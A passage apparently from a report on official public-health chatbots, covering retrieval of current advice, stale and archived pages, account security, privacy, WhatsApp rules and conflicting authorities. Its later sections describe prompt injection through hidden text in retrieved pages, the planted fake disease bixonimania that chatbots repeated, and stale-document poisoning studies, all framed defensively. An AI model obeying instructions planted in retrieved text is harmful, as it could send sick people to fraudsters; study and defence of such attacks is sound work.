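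Eleven language models then answered the questions with the passages provided. Ten scored between 95.6% and 99.5%, and the smallest scored 66.4%. The top scorer, Llama 3.3, had an advantage because it had written the questions. Without the passages, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 92.5%, and people who did a quick web search scored 88%. Most models did best with three to five passages, and adding more mainly introduced distractions.

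These scores probably overstate how well such a system would answer the public, because each question came from a single passage and had an answer in the collection. A frightened parent may use different words from the official page, or ask about something no page covers.

The models did worse when they had to write their own answers, as an official chatbot does. For 760 of the questions, Feldman and colleagues removed the answer options and gave the models up to 15 passages. Another language model graded the replies. Medium and large models nearly always included the main points, but even the best model kept to the guidance in only 64% of its answers. In the rest, it added claims or advice that were not in the relevant passage.

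Some of those additions may have been correct, because the grader had only one passage to check against and the extra advice could have come from another official page. A bigger problem is that the grader was unreliable at judging factual accuracy. Its ratings hardly matched those of two human reviewers, who agreed only moderately with each other. We therefore don't know how many of the written answers contained a factual error, although these systems find the right passage and usually cover its main points.

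The study also used a fixed collection of documents and did not test what happens when advice changes. A system could score 99% on PubHealthBench even if every page in its collection were a year out of date.

### Archived pages

In 2023 the CDC cut its COVID-19 website from more than 4,000 PDFs and web pages to about 760 PDFs and 220 web pages. Government Executive's *CDC rolls out new COVID-19 website* reports that people had found the amount of information overwhelming, and that the old pages would move to an archive. This was a clear improvement for human readers. Deleting the old pages would have been a mistake, because historians and lawyers also need them.

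An AI system that searches CDC's pages could give outdated answers drawn from the agency's archive. If everything CDC removed went there, the archived files outnumber the current ones by more than three to one. They cover the same subjects in the same official style, and the archive's address ends in CDC's domain name, so a filter that accepts only CDC pages would accept all of them.

Government Executive was writing about a website redesign and did not test any AI system, so this is an inference about what a search could return. Still, the precautions take little work. An agency that runs its own generative chatbot, as the US government does with America.gov, can leave the archive out of the collection the chatbot searches. It can also ask search engines to ignore the archive, and put a notice at the top of each old page with the date when the advice ended. The notice also has to be repeated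 in the text of every passage, because a system that splits the page may pass on the paragraph about isolation without the notice at the top.

### Stale copies in the index

A retrieval system normally searches an index, which is a stored copy of the official website's passages and their embeddings, instead of reading the website each time someone asks a question. The index may not include the latest changes to the website.

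The simplest way to update an index is to copy the whole site at regular intervals. If a system does this every night and advice changes at a random time, the index will be out of date for 12 hours on average. If the system receives 3,000 questions a day about the changed subject, about 1,500 of them could get an outdated answer after the website has been corrected.

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using information from the British government's website. Whenever an editor changes a page, the publishing system sends a message that the chatbot's software uses to update its index, according to the developers' page *govuk-chat*. The software locks the page's web address during the update so that two versions can't be indexed at once.

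Even with this method, the software has to remove old text as well as add new text. Suppose the old isolation page had eight passages and the new one has six. If the software overwrites passages by number, the last two old ones stay in the index. If an editor publishes the new advice at a different address, the old page stays in the index until somebody withdraws it. And if the withdrawal message gets lost, the chatbot may keep using a page that is no longer on the website. Regularly rebuilding the whole index removes these leftovers, so an agency should do this even if it also updates individual pages immediately.

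Staff then need to test the answers repeatedly, because a generative chatbot's replies vary. If 5% of its answers about isolation were still outdated, a test of 20 questions would miss the problem 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). About 59 questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one outdated answer. Software can send them in a few minutes, in different wordings and languages, and flag any reply that contains "10 days".

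### When the old and new versions come back together

Meaning-based search is poor at telling two versions of a rule apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions cover the same topic, so they are almost equally similar to the question. The paper also cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks how documents change. VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about document versions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

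An outdated document can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies where the official answer had changed. When a model answered a question correctly from memory, they asked it again with one outdated document. Each document contained advice that had once been official rather than planted misinformation. A Llama model changed to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%.

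Those figures rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they already knew. Official chatbots usually have a similar instruction because the model's own knowledge may be out of date. When the document was current, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. The instruction therefore helps if the collection contains only current advice, but does a lot of harm if it also contains outdated advice.

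Outdated documents can also mislead more capable models. GPT-5.5 could answer nearly all of the medical questions from memory, but one outdated document made 74 of its 83 correct answers wrong.

Showing models the date of each document made little difference on its own when Ahmed and colleagues tested them on 50 changes in advice. The researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the advice was either still in force or already replaced. Once they stated when the advice had stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The large Llama model switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

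"Published 2 March 2021" is therefore a weak label for an agency's old page. "This advice applied until 26 December 2021" is much better, at least if the chatbot uses a large model. The agency would still have to check that the label works in its own system, because the models in this test chose between two given answers, which is easier than writing a reply.

Another remedy is to rank newer passages higher. Ahmed and colleagues did this with sets of one current and two outdated documents, and the share of correct answers that the outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. This modest gain depended on accurate dates. If an editor corrects a spelling mistake on an old page, the system could treat the page as new and rank it too high. The safest approach is to remove replaced advice from the collection so that the model can't confuse it with current advice.

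Sometimes an agency can't remove outdated advice, because people ask what has changed. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,709 changes in clinical guidelines, giving them both the old recommendation and the evidence from the new guideline (*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, 2026). The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but included everything that mattered about it in only 77.9%.

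In December 2021, CDC changed its isolation rule to 5 days of isolation followed by 5 days of mask-wearing. A model could correctly write that isolation lasts 5 days but leave out the mask-wearing, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Not every incomplete answer was dangerous, and 91.6% of the same model's answers were clinically correct. The recommendations were also for doctors and probably more complicated than most advice to the public. When Zeng and colleagues told one small model to prioritize the new evidence, the share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers hardly changed. They also found that models left something out more often when the new recommendation was long, so short, self-contained official pages would probably help more than a better instruction.

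### Assistants that search the web

General-purpose assistants have a harder task than an agency's own chatbot because they have to decide whether to search and then find the right page on the open internet. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia, drawn from 576 official pages. Each question had eight options, and a model had to select every correct option and no others.

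The models could run up to three rounds of searches and open ten pages. Five volunteers answered 150 of the questions using a search engine, with no time limit, and averaged 92.7%. The best model scored 77.3% on those questions and 78.3% on the full set.

| Model | Correct answers | Questions on which it searched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 47.4% |
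| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | at least 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | at least 99% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released more capable models since, so these scores probably understate what the best assistants can do now. The differences in search behaviour will probably last longer, because they depend partly on how each company sets up its product. Gemini 3 Flash answered more than 86% of the questions from memory. If an agency changed a rule after that model's training cutoff, most people who asked about it might get the old rule.

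DeepSeek searched for almost every question and still got nearly half of them wrong, so searching more often isn't enough. To find out why models failed, Liu and colleagues repeated each failed question with the right page supplied and searching switched off. If the model then answered correctly, they checked what it had done the first time. On average, models had not searched in 34.5% of failures and had searched but missed the right page in 37.6%, for a total of 72.1%.

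Only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failed questions stayed wrong when it had the right page. But a model can quote the right page correctly and still give an answer that contradicts it. In one question that stayed wrong, GPT-5.4 had to work out which secondary-school children qualify for an Australian childcare subsidy. According to the official page, the child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. The model repeated both age conditions correctly but then selected "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision".

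When Liu and colleagues gave models the top three results from a single web search, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point over answering from memory. Several rounds of searching raised it by 10 points. In the British study, one search of a small official collection raised most models' accuracy above 95%. The tests differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that an agency's chatbot should search a collection its staff have chosen instead of the open web.

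Accuracy also fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones. This matters in outbreaks, when a city or county may have its own rules on testing sites or school closures. Between 63% and 71% of the pages a model cited were on official government sites. That measure wouldn't separate current pages from old ones, since an archived CDC page would count as official.

CIVI included 907 health questions, but Liu and colleagues give results by country and level of government, with no separate score for health. Assistants in the study often failed to consult the official page, which can lead to outdated advice. How often it did is unknown, because the researchers didn't record how many wrong answers were outdated.

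### WHO's early experiment

WHO launched its generative chatbot S.A.R.A.H. on 2 April 2024. It appeared as a talking human figure, worked in eight languages and covered subjects such as smoking and healthy eating. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021.

*WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reported outdated answers within weeks of the chatbot's launch. The chatbot told a user that the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was still in clinical trials, although the US regulator had approved it in January 2023. When somebody asked whether deaths from hepatitis were increasing, it couldn't give details from a recent report on WHO's own website until the user prompted it again to check the site.

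We can't tell from a few examples in a news report how often S.A.R.A.H. was wrong, and WHO had warned users that the chatbot's answers might not always be accurate. The separate test with ten false health claims, which Harrison and colleagues summarise, was also small. On its page *S.A.R.A.H*, WHO now calls the project a research prototype that is "not currently in active public deployment". GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the chatbot's mistakes are mostly of historical interest. But a better model would also have missed the hepatitis report if it had answered without looking it up.

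### Languages other than English

Retrieval could remove much of the translation delay in scripted chatbots. Staff update one page in English, and the model uses it to answer in Hausa or Bengali. In the earlier example of a chatbot that receives 3,000 questions a day, users of other languages would no longer have to wait three extra days. However, no translator checks the reply before the user sees it.

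Search may also work less well when the question and the page are in different languages. A question in Hausa shares almost no words with an English page, so keyword search helps little and the system depends on an embedding model that handles both languages. Translating the question first can help, but it risks the kind of mistranslation that Mondal and colleagues found in 2022. CIVI used only English, even for Canada. High scores on English questions don't show that a system finds the same page from a question in another language, so an agency needs to test the search in each language.

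Adding translated pages to the collection makes the search easier but can also keep old advice in use. If the agency updates the English page on Monday and the French one on Thursday, a French speaker's question in between will probably match the old French page best. The agency could remove the French page for those three days and let the model answer from the English one. The advice would then be current, but nobody would have checked the translation. That is reasonable for a change in quarantine rules, but less so for instructions on taking a medicine.

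### Letting the model choose an approved answer

An agency can use a language model to match questions to approved answers without letting it write the replies. The chatbot gives the model the user's question and a numbered list of approved answers, and the model returns the number of the answer that fits, or zero if none does. Ordinary software then looks up that answer, checks that it hasn't expired and sends it word for word.

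This is a scripted chatbot with a better way of recognising questions. The model can handle spelling mistakes, slang and languages for which nobody has written training phrases. It can't invent a dose or leave out half a rule, because it only chooses which approved text to show. An intruder would have to change the approved texts to show users false advice, although a misleading question might still make the model choose the wrong text.

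A current language model could also be better at recognising when no answer fits. The German voicebot CovBot wrongly matched 29% of test questions outside its script to an answer about COVID-19. Harrison and colleagues describe how Chloe, the Canadian company chatbot, used a separate language model to screen out questions that its approved sources couldn't answer. A current model could both choose answers and screen out such questions, but staff would have to test it with many questions that have no approved answer, since a model that always picks the nearest one would repeat CovBot's mistake.

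The main drawback of a chatbot that only selects approved answers is that it covers fewer questions. HealthBuddy+ had just over 200 approved answers after three years, whereas the British collection had 5,358 passages. Someone who asks, "I'm pregnant, my son tested positive and I work in a nursing home, what do I do?" may need parts of three answers. A generative chatbot can combine them, but one limited to approved answers has to send all three for her to piece together or refer her to the hotline. The agency also has to rewrite and retranslate every reply when advice changes, which brings back the update delay.

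*A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a chatbot that helps families in South Carolina find services for mothers and children. It searches only 269 records that specialists have reviewed, names its sources, and gives a safe standard reply when it finds nothing relevant. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the answers, and no software checks each statement against the records. Torkian and Zhou tested whether functions such as the emergency message worked, but did not measure accuracy. They also had no regular process yet for rechecking or withdrawing records, so a reviewed record could become outdated and stay in use.

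Another compromise is to have the model copy the key sentence from the official page and let software confirm that the copy is exact. Liu and colleagues used a similar check when building CIVI and discarded any question whose supporting quotation didn't match the page. A chatbot could show the official sentence first and the model's explanation underneath. The check would catch invented rules, but it would accept an exact quotation from an archived page. The explanation could also still be wrong, as the childcare example shows.

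An agency could send approved texts for the few subjects where a mistake is most dangerous or the rules change most often, such as emergency symptoms, medicines and isolation, and let the model compose answers on other subjects, such as clinic opening hours or how a vaccine works. Since people tend to ask the same questions in an outbreak, a few dozen approved answers might cover a large share of the conversations. The software would have to sort each question into one of these groups, and it should use the approved text when the classification is uncertain.

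## What can corrupt, imitate or cut off official answers, and what prevents it?

Up-to-date advice doesn't help someone who is talking to an impostor or can't reach the chatbot. People have imitated or taken over government accounts in several countries, but none of the incidents described below involved a health chatbot. Attackers may have had easier targets, or agencies may not have noticed or disclosed attacks on chatbots. The evidence therefore comes mostly from ordinary social media and messaging accounts, which have similar weaknesses to chatbots because anyone can copy an agency's name and logo or use a stolen password.

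### Accounts that pose as the agency

Impostors can imitate an agency without access to its systems. In June 2026, Zimbabwe's health ministry disowned a fake job advertisement that told applicants to send their details to a WhatsApp number (Kunaka, 2026, *Health ministry exposes WhatsApp job scam*). In November 2026, impostors sent WhatsApp messages in the name of Kuwait's food authority (Madhyamam, 2026, *Kuwait Food Authority Issues WhatsApp Fraud Alert*, in Malayalam). The Philippine health department warned of a Facebook page that posed as a public hospital and promoted a "blood vessel cleansing" cure for high blood pressure (INQUIRER.net, *DOH: FB page uses ex-health official's name to promote false cure*).

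A fake account can be convincing because most of what it posts is true. An X account posing as India's foreign ministry had more than 19,000 followers by July 2026 and reposted material from real ministries and the president (IANS, *MEA Warns of Fake X Account Impersonating Ministry*, 2026). An imitation health chatbot could copy nearly all of a ministry's answers, and a user who checked a few would find nothing wrong.

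The main defence against impostors is for the agency to list every genuine account and number on its own website, which impostors can't edit. Each entry can have a button that opens the right chat, so nobody has to copy a number. A short list is easier to check. When WHO used separate WhatsApp numbers for several languages, an impostor could have presented a false number as the one for another language.

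Platforms also verify some accounts and mark them with a badge. The badge shows that the platform once checked who owned the account, but not who is using it now. In May 2025, intruders took over the verified Facebook page of Bangladesh's foreign ministry and broadcast a gaming site on it.

The chatbot can also tell users what it will never ask for. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* bans organisations from asking for full payment card or identity card numbers on WhatsApp, so a supposed ministry chat that asks for them is either fake or breaking the rules. The policy also bans impersonation, but this helps only after someone finds and reports the false account. During an outbreak, an employee should search for imitations every day.

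### Who can change an answer

In October 2021, Belize's health ministry lost control of a Facebook page that was one of its main ways of reaching the public. In *Ministry of Health & Wellness Opens New Facebook Account* (2021), the ministry said it didn't endorse anything that might still appear there and gave the address of a new page.

The old page had about 36,000 followers, according to the newspaper Amandala, and the intruder seemed to have taken over the email address that the ministry used to manage it. Nothing new had appeared on the page since 7 October, but the intruder could still post false information until Facebook removed it, which Amandala expected to take a long time. The ministry's genuine page was brand new, so anyone comparing the two would have found the intruder's page more established.

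One stolen email account was apparently enough to take over that page. A chatbot is harder to take over if no single account can both edit and release an answer, because an intruder then needs two people's logins. If each account had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 0.04%. The real chance is higher because the same fraudulent email can reach the whole team. Requiring two accounts adds little delay if a second person already checks each change, since that person can also release it.

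The South Carolina chatbot that Torkian and Zhou built for families has no separate roles for editors and administrators within the application. Staff manage its records through the institution's cloud accounts, so the safety of its answers depends on the security of those accounts.

The editor and the releaser both need a login that protects them even if someone tricks them, and a passkey does this better than a password. The employee's phone or security key holds a secret code and uses it to prove their identity to the genuine website. The passkey won't work on an imitation site at another address, and the employee has no password to type in by mistake.

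A passkey can't protect an account that someone has left logged in. In November 2026, India's national cybercrime centre, I4C, advised officials not to stay logged in to WhatsApp Web, which runs in a computer's browser. Someone who gains access to an open session may be able to read the account holder's messages and send others in their name, according to IANS's *Home Ministry flags WhatsApp Web sessions over cyber threats, 'Pak espionage'* (2026). Kapoor notes in *MHA warns against using WhatsApp Web for sensitive official communication* (2026) that closing the browser doesn't end the session.

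I4C issued this advice after investigators found spies in more than 50 defence-related WhatsApp groups, and the advice wasn't about chatbots. Guidance from national cybersecurity agencies on official health chatbots is hard to find. But a health agency has the same problem if its staff answer messages on a shared computer. Its editing software should log people out automatically, and staff should log out of WhatsApp themselves.

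An intruder might also bypass the editing software and change the content store directly. A digital signature can reveal this. When the second employee releases an answer, software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the exact text. The chatbot checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. If somebody changes "14 days" to "4 days" in the content store, the check fails and the chatbot gives the hotline number instead. The agency has to keep the secret key away from the content store, or the intruder could sign the false text too.

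If a signature covers only the text, an intruder could put back last month's answer and the chatbot would accept it, because its signature is still valid. The signature should therefore also cover the version number and expiry date, and the chatbot should refuse any version older than the latest release. Signatures can't detect the agency's own mistakes. If CDC had signed its pages in September 2020, its unreviewed draft about airborne spread could have carried a valid signature.

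The agency should also check the answers from outside. If a chatbot gets 3,000 questions a day about isolation and a false answer stays up for eight hours, 1,000 people will receive it. A program that asks the same question every five minutes and compares the reply with the approved text would limit the number to about ten, provided the chatbot withdraws the false answer automatically. Comparing replies works well when they are scripted. For a generative chatbot, whose wording varies, the program should instead compare the stored source passages with the official pages.

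After withdrawing a corrupted answer, staff need to restore the last good version quickly. A log of who edited and released each text makes that version easy to find, as long as the editors can't alter the log. If the advice has changed since that version, staff should leave the answer withdrawn until they have released a current one.

### The invented disease

People without a login can also corrupt the answers of generative chatbots that search the open web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, showed this by inventing bixonimania, a disease that supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids from looking at screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

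In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model. She invented a researcher and a university because she expected AI systems to give more weight to academic sources. Her team spoke to doctors and patients beforehand to make the experiment as harmless as possible.

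A person who read the papers would have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name meant roughly "lying loser", and the university was in a city that doesn't exist. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these replies answered a question that named the disease, and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies before it suggested bixonimania.

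The fake papers also misled people. A peer-reviewed journal published an article that cited them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made the chatbots treat the condition as more credible.

These accounts of the experiment don't give an error rate, so we can't tell how often a typical user would have heard about bixonimania. The models from 2024 are also long out of date. It isn't certain how the chatbots learned of the disease. Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use for training. But only a few months passed between the first posts and the replies in April, which is little time for new text to get into a finished model, so live web searches probably explain some of the replies.

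An invented name like bixonimania is also the easiest case, because no genuine page contradicts the false ones. A false page about measles would have to compete with thousands of correct ones. The first days of an outbreak are closer to the bixonimania case, because few pages about the new virus exist and many people are asking about it.

### What a closed list of sources removes

An agency can restrict its chatbot's search to a closed list of official sources. The chatbot then can't retrieve a page that a stranger puts on a blog or preprint server, however convincing it is. This removes most of the risk from planted pages, because an attacker has to get into an official website or persuade an official to publish something false.

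The list of allowed sources has to be strict. A rule that allowed any peer-reviewed journal would have let bixonimania in through the article that cited it. Even a government website may carry text written by outsiders, such as public comments or consultation responses, so it's safer to list individual sections or pages than the whole site.

A closed list doesn't remove false information that the model learned in training. If the search finds nothing about bixonimania, the model might still describe it from its training. The chatbot therefore needs to give a standard reply with the hotline number whenever the search finds no relevant passage. Software should apply this rule before the model writes anything, because instructing the model may not be enough. Models often go beyond the passages they are given, as they did in the British test.

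The chatbot also depends on the security of every site on its list. If an intruder changes a ministry's web page, the chatbot may copy the false text into its index within minutes. It would help to delay unusual changes briefly, for example by having an employee confirm any new version of a page that changes a dose, a telephone number or a number of days. People often need those changes most urgently, so this works only if someone is on call.

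### Hidden instructions in retrieved text

A planted page can contain instructions to the model as well as false facts. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. It can happen because the model receives the agency's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all as text. If a passage tells AI systems to recommend a certain product, the model may follow that instruction as if the agency had written it. People reading the page may not notice the instruction, because a web page can contain text that browsers don't display.

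Developers train models to ignore instructions planted in web pages, but an agency shouldn't rely on that alone. Limiting the chatbot to a closed list of approved sources keeps out most text written by strangers. The indexing software can also discard any text that a visitor to the page wouldn't see.

Other precautions limit the damage if a hidden instruction gets through. Software can check each reply and remove any link or telephone number that isn't on an approved list, so the model can't send a sick person to a fraudster. The model also shouldn't be able to read other users' conversations or edit the content store. An attacker could then still distort answers, but couldn't use the model to steal data or change the official texts.

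Users can type instructions too, but this is usually less serious because one person's message affects only that person's conversation. A screenshot of an official chatbot giving absurd advice could still spread widely and embarrass the agency. A chatbot that only selects approved answers avoids this because no message can make it write new text.

### What users disclose

People tell a health chatbot things they may not want their employer or family to know. Torkian and Zhou let users of their prototype stay anonymous and ask them not to enter identifying information, but a parent could still type a child's name and illness. The cloud supplier encrypts the stored conversations. Torkian and Zhou describe the locally stored logs as the main gap in their protection. The prototype doesn't remove personal details from messages or limit how long it keeps them, and it has no formal policy on who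 may read the logs.

The simplest way to protect conversations from theft is to store less data. If a chatbot has 3,000 conversations a day, a thief could take about 1.1 million if it keeps them for a year, but 90,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. Staff still need to read recent questions to find out what the chatbot can't answer, but they don't need names or telephone numbers. Software can remove most of these details before anyone reads the messages, and the agency can keep weekly totals for each subject after it deletes the text.

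The choice of channel also affects privacy. A website chatbot can answer without knowing who is asking, but a WhatsApp conversation usually reveals the user's telephone number, so a message such as "I tested positive, can I go to work?" becomes a health record about someone the agency could identify.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection. An agency may use such data only on grounds listed in the regulation, such as public health if the law provides suitable safeguards. It must collect no more data than it needs and delete them when it no longer needs them. It normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to report it to the data protection regulator. The agency remains responsible for data that a supplier handles on its behalf, so its contract should set out what the supplier may do with users' messages, including whether it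 may train AI on them.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA applies mainly to health insurers, care providers and the companies that work for them. It may not cover a health department that only answers general questions.

WhatsApp also bars organisations from using it to send or request health information if the law requires a more secure system for that information. A chatbot that explains measles symptoms to everyone is unlikely to break this rule, but one that asks users to report their symptoms, as Malawi's did, needs a legal check first.

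### What WhatsApp allows and charges

Meta requires government bodies to connect to WhatsApp's business platform through a company it calls a solution provider, so a health agency's chatbot depends on both Meta and that company. Military services may not use the platform at all, which could be a problem in countries where the army runs hospitals or vaccination sites.

Meta can restrict, at its own discretion, an account that receives a lot of negative feedback. A chatbot about a controversial vaccine might attract complaints even if all its answers were correct. Meta can also change most of its rules without notice.

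WhatsApp's rules on AI changed several times within a year. In October 2025, Meta announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants, which took effect on 15 January 2026. In March it readmitted them in Europe for a fee. On 9 June the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to restore their free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or June 2029 at the latest, and Meta said it would appeal (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

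As of 15 October 2026, Meta still banned general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp except where the law required it to allow them. According to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, those places were Brazil, Türkiye and the 30 countries of the European Economic Area.

The ban probably doesn't apply to a ministry's chatbot that answers only health questions. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* quotes the terms, which cover services where AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" function. Meta also expects, in its pricing rules, that organisations may use another company's AI to write their replies. Still, a generative chatbot that discusses any subject looks much like a general-purpose assistant. An agency outside the exempt countries should keep its chatbot to health subjects and ask its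 solution provider to confirm in writing that Meta allows it. The rule is unlikely to affect scripted chatbots.

Meta also began charging for each reply to users on 1 October 2026, after replies had been free since November 2024. Prices vary by country. In Brazil, the rate for comparable messages in July was 0.68 US cents. The 37 institutions that McKillop and colleagues studied in 2020 sent 6.8 million messages in about four months, which would cost around $46,000 at that rate. Most health ministries could afford this, but the bill rises with the number of questions, so it would be highest during an outbreak. Each menu also counts as a message, so getting users to their answer in fewer steps would save money.

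Meta warned that it would stop delivering replies for any solution provider without a payment method on file. An agency's chatbot replies could therefore stop reaching users because its provider had not registered one. The agency should ask who pays Meta and what would happen if a payment failed at a weekend.

WhatsApp also limits how an agency can correct old answers. A chatbot may reply freely for 24 hours after a user's last message. After that, it can send only message templates that Meta has approved, and only to people who have agreed to receive them. Before an emergency, an agency that wants to send correction notices should get approval for a general template with blanks for the subject and the new advice.

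### A channel that still works

A channel that fails 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. Two such channels would be down at the same time for less than an hour a year if their failures were unrelated. In Malawi, however, the chatbot and the emergency call centre were both out of service for about four months in 2021.

A ministry's WhatsApp and website chatbots may use the same content store and the same language model, in which case both chatbots fail if the store or the model does. When Belize's ministry lost its Facebook page, it also directed people to Instagram, which has the same owner. That helped because only one account had gone, but it would have helped little if the company had restricted the ministry or had a general failure.

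The second channel should therefore have its own supplier, logins and budget. It can be much simpler than the first. A recorded telephone message and a plain web page on a separate server, with answers to the 20 most common questions, would cover much of what people ask in an outbreak. An agency with a generative chatbot should also keep a set of approved replies that the software can send automatically if the language model is unavailable.

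People need to know about the second channel before the first one fails. The chatbot can give the hotline number at the start of every conversation, and posters can list both the chatbot and the hotline. Meta requires automated WhatsApp services to offer another way to get help, such as a telephone number or a website. To check whether other channels depend on the main chatbot in ways it hasn't noticed, the agency can switch the chatbot off for an hour on a quiet morning and see what else stops working.

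## What should an official chatbot say when health authorities disagree?

When authorities disagree about a rule, such as how long to isolate, an official chatbot should usually give the advice of the authority responsible for the user's location and mention that other official advice differs. When they disagree about a fact, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease, the answer should follow the evidence wherever the user is. Updating the chatbot quickly doesn't settle either kind of disagreement, because an answer can match an agency's newest page and still be wrong.

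### Current and correct

In November 2025, CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network complained that the page "used to be about how vaccines do not cause autism" (KFF Health News). The new version called that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Larson (2025), who has a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, objected to this passage in a formal request that CDC take the page down.

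Researchers in several countries have looked for a link between childhood vaccines and autism in very large groups of children and found none. The new wording relies on the fact that no study can rule out a tiny effect. A study can only show that any effect is smaller than some limit, which bigger studies can lower but never bring to zero. "Not ruled out" is therefore true of almost any suspected harm, and it gives a parent no idea how likely the harm is. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who had supported Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary, wrote that childhood vaccines "will not cause autism" and that any statement to the contrary was wrong, according to The Atlanta Voice.

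If a chatbot's index had still contained the old page a day after the change, its answer would have been outdated but better supported by the evidence than one based on the new page. A faster update would have made its answer worse. Signatures and outside checks would not have helped, because CDC made the change itself.

Health authorities can also agree on the evidence but set different rules. Two agencies can accept the same studies of how long people stay infectious and still choose different isolation periods, because one gives more weight to preventing infections and the other to lost wages and missed school. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. The user then needs to know which rule applies to them.

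### Official advice in the United States since 2025

The change to the autism page was one of several in federal health advice. In September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women not to take acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, and linked vaccines to autism on what he described as a hunch, according to TribLive's *Health Now*. That autumn, the vaccine advisers Kennedy had chosen for CDC questioned whether babies should be vaccinated against hepatitis B.

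Other authorities began to publish their own advice. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, a decision CDC had left to parents and their doctors. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance and issued joint vaccine recommendations in September. The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, has its own immunization recommendations for the respiratory virus season on its patient site, *Did you ask your doctor*.

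The dispute continued in 2026. In August, Trump issued an order on childhood vaccines, which he publicly blamed for a rise in autism. A week later, Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*). Earlier that month, the fact-check *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) had found false, misleading and baseless claims in Kennedy's statements about autism, vaccination and acetaminophen.

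By October the disagreement had reached the courts. Viral Truths, a website about vaccines, lists news reports that New York and Vermont had joined more than a dozen states in challenging Kennedy's vaccine decisions, and that the administration had appealed a ruling that blocked his appointees from the vaccine advisory panel.

Courts can change when an agency's advice applies, so a chatbot can't rely only on the effective and expiry dates the agency sets. A judge can suspend a decision, and an appeal court can restore it the following week. The content store therefore needs a way to mark advice as suspended and to hold the text that applies in the meantime. Otherwise staff may delete an answer that they have to rewrite and translate again a few days later.

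### What happened at America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about the whole federal government, including health. The administration wants it to become the main portal for federal services (Washenko (2026), in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*). It runs on two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The White House promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder points out that its health answers cite the CDC and other agencies that Kennedy runs.

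On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients "a second opinion that is much better informed than any doctor". A second opinion is useful mainly because it comes from someone who didn't give the first. America.gov can't give an independent opinion on CDC's advice if its answers come from CDC's pages.

Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. She published the results, which included both right and wrong answers, the day after the launch. A test this small can reveal kinds of error, but it can't give a reliable error rate for the public's questions, which may be quite different from a specialist's.

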